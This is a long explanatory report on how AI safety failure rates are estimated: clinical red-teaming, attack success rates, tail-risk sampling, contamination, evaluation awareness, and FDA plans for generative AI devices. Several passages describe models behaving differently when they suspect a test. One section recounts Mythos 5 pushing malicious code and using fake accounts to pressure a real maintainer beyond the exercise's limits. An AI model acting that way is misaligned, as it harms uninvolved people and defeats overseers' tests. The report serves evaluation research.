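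Adversarial testing also changes the meaning of "unsafe" from how often a model fails in use, which random conversations measured, to whether a determined search can make it fail. A model that withstands expert attackers may still give bad advice when an ordinary patient asks a question the attackers didn't think of.

### Clinical red-teaming

In medicine, clinicians can do the adversarial testing. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), Chang, Farah and colleagues brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to test models on realistic clinical tasks, such as drafting a treatment plan or summarising a patient's notes. Their 376 prompts went to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access, and later to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the event. Six medically trained reviewers checked the answers for danger to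 patients, breaches of privacy, factual errors and bias.

Of the 1,504 responses, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors. GPT-3.5 gave the most, 97 out of 376, compared with 62 for GPT-4 and 77 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 answered 30 November when asked for the due date of a pregnant 16-year-old whose last period was on 1 September. GPT-4 agreed to draft a letter telling a man that he had brain cancer, for his doctor to leave in the lobby of his workplace.

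These examples are good evidence that the failures exist. The 20.1% doesn't estimate how often doctors get bad answers, because the participants were trying to stress the models and nobody knows how often clinicians make similar requests. Chang and colleagues compare the figure with rates of about 17% to 18% in earlier studies of other tasks, and attribute the difference to their own prompts being more conversational and cluttered. Neither the similarity nor the difference means much, because people chose the prompts in such different ways.

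Comparing models on the same prompts is sounder. Of the 376 prompts, 81 got an appropriate answer from GPT-3.5 but an inappropriate one from at least one newer version. An update can therefore introduce failures even when it improves the average. Some of the 81 may be due to chance, though, because each version answered each prompt only once. All four versions gave inappropriate answers to twelve of the prompts.

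Newer studies automate the attacker and report much higher failure rates. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, took exam questions that each of 16 models had answered correctly. An automated attacker then altered each question for up to five rounds, using the model's replies to choose its next change. By the end, the models had got 94% of the questions wrong. That is the success rate of the whole search, and the rate for a single round could be much lower. An independent 43% chance of success in each of five rounds would be enough to produce it.

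Selection also affects Pan and colleagues' results on fabricated and mistaken facts. They used 131 prompts from an earlier Stanford red-teaming collection, which were kept because older models had failed on all of them. The average failure rate on these prompts was 62.6% for nine proprietary models and 72.5% for six open ones. In Chang and colleagues' less selective collection, about 10% of responses contained factual errors. The models and graders also differed, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but models that fail 63% of the time on prompts chosen for past failures could fail far less often in ordinary use.

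### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

People often use attack success rates to rank models or attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this is justified only if the rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They find that published comparisons often fail one or both of these conditions.

In one such comparison, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request with one method and kept the one most likely to count as a success, but generated only one response with the other method. The first method appeared far better, with a success rate of 89% against 31%. If each reply to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 replies will be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old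 one.

Either way of counting can be useful. A patient who asks once cares about the 1%, while a company whose users will ask thousands of times should expect the harmful reply to appear. But rates counted in different ways should not be compared with each other.

The grader can also create a difference between two models. If the true failure rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = s · α + f · (1 − α)

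where s is the share of real failures that the grader catches and f is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if s and f are 76% and 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. Reporting the grader's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

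For rare failures, the grader's false-positive rate, f, matters most. Suppose a model fails in one of every 100,000 conversations and the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 acceptable conversations. A sample of 100,000 would then produce about 100 false alarms for one real failure, and people would have to check every flag to estimate the failure rate.

Some prompts labelled harmful aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 such prompts and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities. A model that answered the other nine would look vulnerable for giving reasonable replies.

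### Oversampling risky cases and reweighting them

A tester can concentrate on dangerous cases and still estimate how often failures occur, if they know the chance of choosing each case. This uses the same weighting that recovered the invented health assistant's average from a test with equal numbers of each kind of question.

Suppose a simple filter flags one conversation in 1,000 as risky, perhaps because it mentions an overdose. The assistant fails in 0.5% of flagged conversations and never in the others, though the tester doesn't know it never fails there. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.005, or five per million conversations. The tester can grade 20,000 conversations.

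| | Random sample of 20,000 | 10,000 flagged and 10,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected in the sample | 0.1 | 50 |
| Typical estimate of the overall rate | 0 | 5 per million |
| Upper limit on the overall rate | 150 per million | About 300 per million |

The second design gives a good estimate of the failure rate. The 50 failures imply a rate of 0.5% among flagged conversations. Multiplying that by the flagged conversations' share of traffic gives an overall rate of five per million, with a margin of error of about 1.4 per million. The random sample has a 90% chance of containing no failures at all.

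The last row is less encouraging because the second design has only 10,000 unflagged conversations. By the rule of three, their failure rate could be as high as 300 per million, and since they make up 99.9% of the traffic, the overall rate could be almost as high. A single failure among them would raise the estimated overall rate by 100 per million. Oversampling measures the failure rate in flagged conversations much more precisely, but it can't rule out failures among the rest.

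Williams and colleagues propose this approach for future versions of deployment simulation, though it would still miss failures caused by new features that the old conversations don't use.

The tester can also oversample the model's answers. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each one by how likely the real model was to produce it:

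estimate = (1/k) · Σ [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x)

Here k is the number of answers, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the real model and the altered one. h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers and the altered one gives the same answer once in ten. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.001. In 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the real model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

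On 313 harmful requests and five small models, the method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once in the most predictable setting, but direct sampling with 10,000 answers per request produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Small changes in wording greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording therefore shows little about how the model will respond when many people ask for the same thing in their own words.

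The method requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for the leading proprietary models. It also relies on another model to judge harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. They haven't yet applied it to a realistic mix of ordinary questions, though they say doing so would be extremely valuable.

### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

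Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model fails when it receives that prompt, instead of recording whether it failed. Two prompts may both get safe answers in a test even though the chance of failure is one in a billion for the first and one in a thousand for the second. Counting failures would treat the two prompts alike, although the second is a warning.

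They rank the prompts by elicitation probability and see how quickly the values rise towards the top. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c − d · log n

where c and d are constants. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger n.

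In practice, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 0.1% of the time. The line then predicts about 0.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000. Even if none of the 1,000 prompts had yet produced a failure, a developer could learn from them that wider use would probably include a prompt that fails quite often.

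Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for forecasting the single worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. That margin is wide, but such forecasts may still distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million.

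Small risks add up even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk by simulating deployment with probabilities taken from the test and from the fitted line.

These forecasts get around Kaur's boundary because a probability contains more information than a test result with no failures. But they depend on the pattern among the top ten prompts continuing. The method is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test, and the researchers checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails.

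Calculating the probabilities also takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although many other sentences could be just as harmful. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates instead. From 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they forecast the risk in the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. All the rewordings came from the same 309 requests and were split at random, so nearly every request in the second group was similar to one in the first.

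### Attack benchmarks and ordinary conversations

Two findings seem to conflict on how closely adversarial tests relate to ordinary use. Kaur compared the text of two public attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from a public collection of chats. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on a word-based measure and 0.19 on a meaning-based one, where 1 means two texts match. Their average similarity to the real questions was 0.057 on the first measure and 0.055 on the second.

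Part of this gap would appear with any narrow set of prompts, since ordinary questions cover subjects as different as recipes, software and rashes. Kaur adds that the chats represent ordinary use, so the comparison can't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks. The result does show that a score on these benchmarks shouldn't be read as the failure rate the public would see.

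Sheahan and Carroll found surprising agreement between model rankings based on real users' conversations and on adversarial tests. They took 10,000 WildChat conversations, had 15 models from four companies write the next reply, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained any behaviour it considered misaligned. For 11 of the models, they also had results from Petri, an automated tool developed at Anthropic that tests models in invented conversations designed to draw out deception, help with misuse and other serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.97 and put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

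Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two methods and say they don't know which is right. WildChat may pick up a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how models act when the stakes are high, in which case everyday conversations would provide useful evidence about rarer and more dangerous failures. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making up facts or agreeing too readily to a request. Both methods would then be measuring ordinary quality, and their agreement would provide little evidence about serious misbehaviour.

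Both rankings also followed a similar trend over time, which by itself would produce some correlation. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have been biased towards OpenAI's products. Using a different judge hardly changed the WildChat ranking, but that judge was an OpenAI model too.

The findings are compatible, because two tests can use very different texts and still rank models in the same order. Agreement on the ranking doesn't show that either test estimates failure rates correctly. By the rule of three, even 10,000 conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.03%, so the WildChat ranking must mainly reflect fairly common faults. A model's common faults might still predict its rare ones.

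OpenAI's challenging prompts were poor at predicting changes in particular kinds of failure, which is a reason for caution. Models can rank in much the same overall order on two tests even if one of the tests is a poor guide to any single danger. A better check would be to rank the 11 models again using only the most serious failures in Petri's scenarios. If the order still matched WildChat's, the first explanation would be much more plausible.

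## Is a test still representative if the model recognises it or has seen it?

Sampling theory assumes that choosing a case for a test doesn't change the result. An X-ray, for example, doesn't become easier to read because a tester picked it. This assumption can fail with a language model, which may have seen the question in training and remember the answer, or may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Even a test set that matches the target distribution perfectly can then give the wrong error rate, because the loss L(x) in the test differs from the loss in use.

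### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. Suppose a share c of the questions has leaked, and the model's error rate is R on new questions and R₀ on leaked ones. Then

measured error = (1 − c) · R + c · R₀

If 30% of the invented health assistant's test questions have leaked and the assistant gets all of those right, its measured error rate is 1.8% instead of 2.55%. Leaks can also make a worse model look better. On the same test, a model with a true error rate of 12% that had seen the leaked questions would have a measured rate of 8.4%, lower than the 10% of a model that had seen none of them and whose true rate is 10%.

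The developer of an X-ray model can check that no patient is in both the training data and the test. Outsiders don't have the training data for most general-purpose models, so they look for traces of the test in the model's output instead. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reports two such checks on 11 fairly small open models, using a public test of 400 questions. One check gave each model the first 60% of a question and compared its continuation with the missing 40%. The other measured how predictable the wording was to the model, compared with similar questions.

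Neither check showed signs of memorisation. The continuations had little in common with the real questions, and the test questions were less predictable than the comparison set for every model. Earlier researchers had excluded one of the three model families, Qwen 2.5, because mathematics benchmarks suggested contamination, so suspected contamination on one test may not mean contamination on another. But Manek warns that the comparison questions partly overlapped with the test, and that the checks can't rule out a broader familiarity with the subject. The checks could also miss a paraphrased or translated copy.

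Testers usually try to avoid questions the model has seen by keeping them private, writing new ones or rewording old ones. Private questions are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check what they represent, and testers lose control of them when they send them to a model on another company's servers. Questions written after the model's training ended can't have leaked into its training data, but they may be harder or easier than the previous set. Testers can measure that difference by running an older model on both sets, if the supplier still offers it. Rewording prevents a model from matching a question word for word, but the model may still have memorised the method or the answer, and the new wording can itself change how it responds.

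Real conversations can also end up in training data. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations that OpenAI may also use to improve its models, so a tester using this method has to make sure that the sampled conversations weren't used for training. WildChat has been public long enough that newer models may well have been trained on it.

### Three measures of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to say, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. For detection, a separate copy of the model classified each complete transcript as a test or real use. For stated awareness, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as intended). A second monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model's work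 is overseen or graded.

The researchers applied these measures to real conversations, simulated deployments and six groups of traditional tests. These tests included both public and private ones, and covered mathematics, programming, cheating and scheming.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classified the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning stated that this was an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
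| Reasoning considered oversight or grading | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

All three rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. But this comparison used GPT-5.2's own past conversations, and a forecast made before release has to use an older model's.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Let a be the share of test cases that the model takes for tests and b the share of real cases that it takes for tests. If the two sets of cases are otherwise alike, then

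test error − real error = (a − b) · (Eₜ − Eᵣ)

where Eₜ is the error rate when the model believes it is in a test and Eᵣ is the rate when it doesn't. The gap disappears if the model recognises tests no more often than it mistakes real use for a test, or if its belief makes no difference.

Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 1% of the time otherwise, and that it suspects a test whenever the detector would. If its failure rate in real use is 0.95%, a traditional test with 99% detection would give a rate of 0.11%. A simulated deployment with 14% detection, the highest that a factor of 2.6 allows, would give 0.87%. The simulation's estimate is much closer to the real rate, and producing it doesn't require knowing how the model's belief affects its behaviour.

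### How well newer models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model questions such as whether a conversation arose from a genuine need or was part of a benchmark, and combined the answers into a score. The AUC for separating tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

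The newest model from each proprietary developer did best, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.87 and GPT-5.4 0.83. All three have since been superseded, so these scores probably understate what the leading models can do now. Size alone doesn't explain the trend, though. In the small open models that Manek studied, the internal signal that separates tests from real use weakened with size in Gemma 2, and both rose and fell as size increased in Qwen 2.5.

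These scores are lower than OpenAI's near-perfect detection might suggest, probably because the transcripts were harder to tell apart. The tests included GDPval, a benchmark of tasks that professionals based on their own work. GPT-5.4 almost always classified GDPval transcripts as real use when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind them, but usually classified the same transcripts as tests when asked about their origin. Both answers are reasonable for a realistic benchmark task, but they show how much the measurement depends on the question. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some models' AUC by up to 0.08, more than the difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

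The source of the real conversations also affected the results. Every model that judged the transcripts found the ones written by Claude Opus 4.5 most like real use. Such differences between models' transcripts persisted when the researchers replaced up to nine of the final messages with the judging model's own. Deployment simulation replaces only the last reply, so traces of the older model's style will remain. These traces could distort a measurement of a model's suspicion, though nobody has shown that they make a model suspicious.

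### The exam format objection

A detector may react only to the form of an exam, without recognising that someone is studying the model. Williams and colleagues found that their detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

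Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, identified a pattern in Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity that separates tests from real use. They then looked for it in four sets of prompts meant to study deception. Using this pattern, they classified 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like and between 81% and 100% in the others. But they also misclassified some real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems.

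The objection is stronger for tests of knowledge than for tests of conduct. A model that recognises a competition problem has no obvious reason to solve it differently, and OpenAI found no case in its capability tests of a model saying that its alignment was being tested. But a model that has learned to behave well in exam-like settings could pass a test of conduct without knowing it is being observed, and still behave badly in an ordinary conversation. The detection rate therefore shows that tests and real use look different, which is itself a problem for representativeness, but it can't show how much the difference matters.

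Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but doesn't make it look like real use. The detector recognised OpenAI's private tests as easily as its public ones.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

People often behave differently when they know someone is observing them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports that awareness of a test can also change a model's behaviour. The model may refuse a harmful request because it recognises a safety test, or comply because it considers the situation hypothetical. A test score can therefore overstate or understate how safe the model is.

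*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) describes a model deliberately trained to write code differently when tested. When the researchers altered its internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, it behaved during tests as if it were in real use. This shows that awareness of a test can cause a model to change its behaviour, but it doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers trained this model to do so.

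Evidence also comes from models without this special training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at Apollo Research, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the statements about being tested in a model's reasoning. The edits had only a partial effect on the model's covert misbehaviour, and the researchers didn't know why. They suggested, among other explanations, that removing the visible statements might leave some awareness behind.

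A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open models it examined almost never said they were being tested, and warns that a model could still act on awareness it doesn't express. The rate of stated awareness is therefore only a minimum estimate of how often models recognise a test.

### The UK institute's replays

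In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure him into accepting it. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In its reasoning, the model described the people it was attacking as part of the exercise.

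*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulated environment, starting from a summary of the model's work just before the attack. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, though when asked separately it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

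They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
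| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's clean record is not very reassuring, because the model mostly gave up when an attack looked too difficult. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 have much lower attack rates and mostly gave better reasons for not attacking, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence that the newer models are better aligned. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts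 to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

If Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs, it would have to recognise 99.5% of these exercises to produce the observed rate of 0.3%. That is a high share, but OpenAI's detector did about as well on traditional tests when asked directly. If better training had cut the attack rate in unrecognised exercises to 6%, Mythos 5.1 would only have to recognise 95% of the exercises. The 0.3% rate is therefore consistent with training having almost eliminated the attacks, not having reduced them, or anything in between.

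Repeating the exercises with the newer models' awareness suppressed internally could narrow that range. Anthropic is best placed to do this, since it has access to its models' internal activity.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed nobody could be hurt. The measured attack rate could therefore rise if a model suspects a simulation and fall if it suspects an alignment test.

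Järviniemi and colleagues would still treat such attacks as important evidence. The attacks were outside the task's limits even in a simulation, and Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated. The researchers also cite an OpenAI finding that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. A model that misbehaves only when it believes nothing is real can therefore misbehave in real use.

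### Consequences for the three approaches

Deployment sampling comes closest to making tests look like real use. Its advantage is clearest for conversations, because a long task with tools gives the model many more chances to notice something odd, such as an invented website that returns an impossible result. Testers therefore need to measure test awareness separately for each kind of product.

A stratified suite is more exposed to both problems, because its questions are often public, reused and written like exam questions. Reweighting doesn't help if the model recognises some strata more easily than others. If the health assistant took more care with emergencies that looked like test questions, the measured error rate for emergencies would be too low whatever their weight. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how easily models recognise a benchmark alongside their scores on it. Testers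 can also replace exam questions with plausible tasks, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was.

In adversarial testing, recognition mainly weakens the evidence from failed attacks. The team in the earlier example broke 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed attack cut the odds that a model was unsafe by a factor of nine. If unsafe models recognised half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and held back, the team would break only 45% of unsafe models, and a failed attack would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.6. When an attack succeeds, the tester should check whether it depended on the model believing that the situation wasn't real.

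## What do regulators propose for devices built on general-purpose models?

In August 2026 the FDA acknowledged that the traditional way of evaluating software, extensive testing on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may not suit devices that use generative AI. Its reason was that people may put so many different things to such a device, and get so many different answers, that no company could realistically test enough of them. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the passage and reports that the agency is considering an approach inspired by how clinicians qualify.

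The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. It changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it describes. The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, its decisions on individual products showed companies what it would accept.

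For generative AI there are hardly any such decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, a product that includes a language model and that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs underneath, which may explain why sources differ on whether to count it. A tester can list the protocol's possible decisions, but not all the conversations that could lead to them.

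### How much evidence each device would need

The FDA would judge the risk of each function on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts. At the low end, it gives information, such as a cardiovascular risk score. Further up, it directs the user towards an action, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts alone. The second scale is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides words in both cases. Software that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep infection would rank below software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

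A company would need more evidence for a function that ranks high on both scales. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the rank, because the FDA would look at what the output leads people to do. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop on intended purpose rejected disclaimers for a similar reason. The FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since one that starts with information can drift into advice. The company would have to study real people's conversations with the device to learn which developments are likely before it could decide how much testing the device requires.

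The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but says the line between informing and directing isn't self-evident. If a small difference in description led to much heavier requirements, companies might design products around the line instead of the risk. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose models, also objects to treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. The FDA suggests doing so because patients often can't check an output. That seems a good reason for a chatbot that recommends changing a dose tonight, but a weaker one for a tool that prepares questions for next week's appointment.

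Covington points out a larger gap. The FDA hasn't explained how much evidence it would want for each combination of independence and harm, or how the combinations correspond to its three existing device classes.

### Ten elements of competence

The evaluation before sale would have two parts. In the first, which the FDA calls benchmarking, the company would test the device without patients on up to ten elements, chosen according to the device's intended use and risk. Innolitics gives the full list. The last column below, which is not the FDA's, shows the main kind of test each element requires.

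| Element | What testers would look for | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Sending people to care when they need it, and only then | Stratum chosen for its importance |
| Staying within scope | Resisting manipulation and drift, without refusing too much | Adversarial |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated facts | Stratum |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special populations | Stratum |
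| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early | Stratum, tested in conversation |
| Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, implausible values | Stratum |
| Communication | Clear language, empathy, users trusting the device too much | Stratum, judged with users in mind |
| Robustness | Same answer after rewording, repetition or a long conversation | Variations on the same case |
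| Performance in subgroups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent or literacy | Strata of users |
| Acting as an agent | Noticing tool errors, asking a human before irreversible steps | Stratum, partly adversarial |

This is essentially a stratified test suite with an adversarial part. A company could use real cases in any stratum, but none of the ten elements is defined as a random sample of the device's use.

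If each element has its own pass mark, nobody has to choose weights to combine knowledge and communication into one score. But a device that has to pass every element can easily fail one by chance. If an acceptable device has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60% chance of passing them all. The company can reduce that risk by using larger tests, or the regulator can lower the pass marks, though lower marks would let more bad devices through.

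How common each kind of question is also matters when a pass mark involves a trade-off. The FDA would count missing an emergency as a failure, but also sending everybody to hospital. Suppose 1% of the questions put to the invented health assistant concern emergencies. One version misses 10% of the emergencies and sends 5% of everybody else to hospital unnecessarily. A more cautious version misses only 5% but sends 15% of the others. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the cautious version causes two extra false alarms for each additional emergency it catches. In real use it causes 198, because there are 99 other questions for every emergency. Whoever sets the pass mark needs to know how common emergencies are to decide whether the extra false alarms are worthwhile.

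Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, makes the more basic criticism that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. A company should derive its acceptance criteria from those requirements, and in her view the question of how to write them should arguably come before any discussion of risk or tests. For IDx-DR, the company could turn "detects more than mild retinopathy" into a sensitivity goal of 85%, but it is harder to turn "answers questions about diabetes" into a list of what a good answer must contain.

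Commentators also disagree about who should write the tests. The law firm WSGR explains that benchmarks could be published and reusable, or a company could make them for its own device. Innolitics would welcome a common benchmark because reviewers could compare scores across products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to develop its standards with industry and standards bodies, and to focus on the tasks in each device's intended use. A common benchmark would represent any particular device's use less well than one made for that device.

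The FDA also names three weaknesses of public tests: contamination, a lack of representativeness, and saturation, which happens when scores are too close to the maximum to separate good devices from better ones. It asks whether qualified third parties could hold test data that developers never see. That would reduce contamination, but the third party would still need to obtain cases that resemble actual use.

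Synthetic cases and simulated patients could supply many tests. The FDA asks how companies should account for the differences between synthetic and real data, a sensible concern because simulated users in an earlier study gave more positive feedback than real people did. The FDA would also require graders, whether people or language models, to be independent of both the device company and the model's developer. This removes a conflict of interest, but a grader model from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

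Even a long list of strata can leave people out. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, autism advocate Ruttenberg (2026) objects that the discussion paper never mentions neurodivergent users. An autistic person may describe pain or distress in a way that a test based on dialect and literacy wouldn't cover. A random sample of users would include some autistic people even if no one thought to include them, though perhaps too few to measure how well the device served them.

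### The finished device and the model inside it

The FDA would evaluate the device as people will use it, with its instructions, safeguards and interface, and wouldn't accept results for the underlying model alone. Vishwarupe and colleagues reached the same conclusion. This approach also narrows what the tester has to cover, because a company that sells a device has to say what it is for, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model.

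The rule leaves the device company dependent on the model's developer, which may know much more about the model. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device companies could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission, but the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. It might also help a tester judge whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

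A developer may see little reason to take part. The FDA mentions a "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Developers might agree to provide the files if device companies preferred suppliers that did, as Innolitics expects. But device companies may not be important enough customers to persuade a developer with hundreds of millions of other users.

Developers also change their models. The FDA asks how a device maker should detect and respond to an update it didn't initiate, and Covington lists contracts and technical controls among the possible answers. A contract that fixes the model version until the device maker has repeated its tests would keep the old results valid. Without one, patients could be using a model that nobody has tested in that device.

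### Five ways to confirm the results

Good results on the ten elements might not carry over to a clinic, so the second part of the evaluation is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure, and would not require the most demanding one in every case. The limits in the last column follow from how each method works.

| Method | Where the cases come from | What it can't show |
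|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Past inputs from real patients | How patients would have answered the device's own questions |
| Shadow deployment | Current patients, with the outputs kept out of their care | How staff or patients would respond to the outputs |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors who play patients | How often real patients bring each problem |
| Clinician adjudication | Real cases, with clinicians judging the outputs | Results for kinds of case the company didn't select |
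| Prospective study | New patients, whom researchers follow | Very rare failures, and results in very different places |

Four of the five can sample from actual use, which benchmarking does not do, but only at the sites and during the periods that the company chooses.

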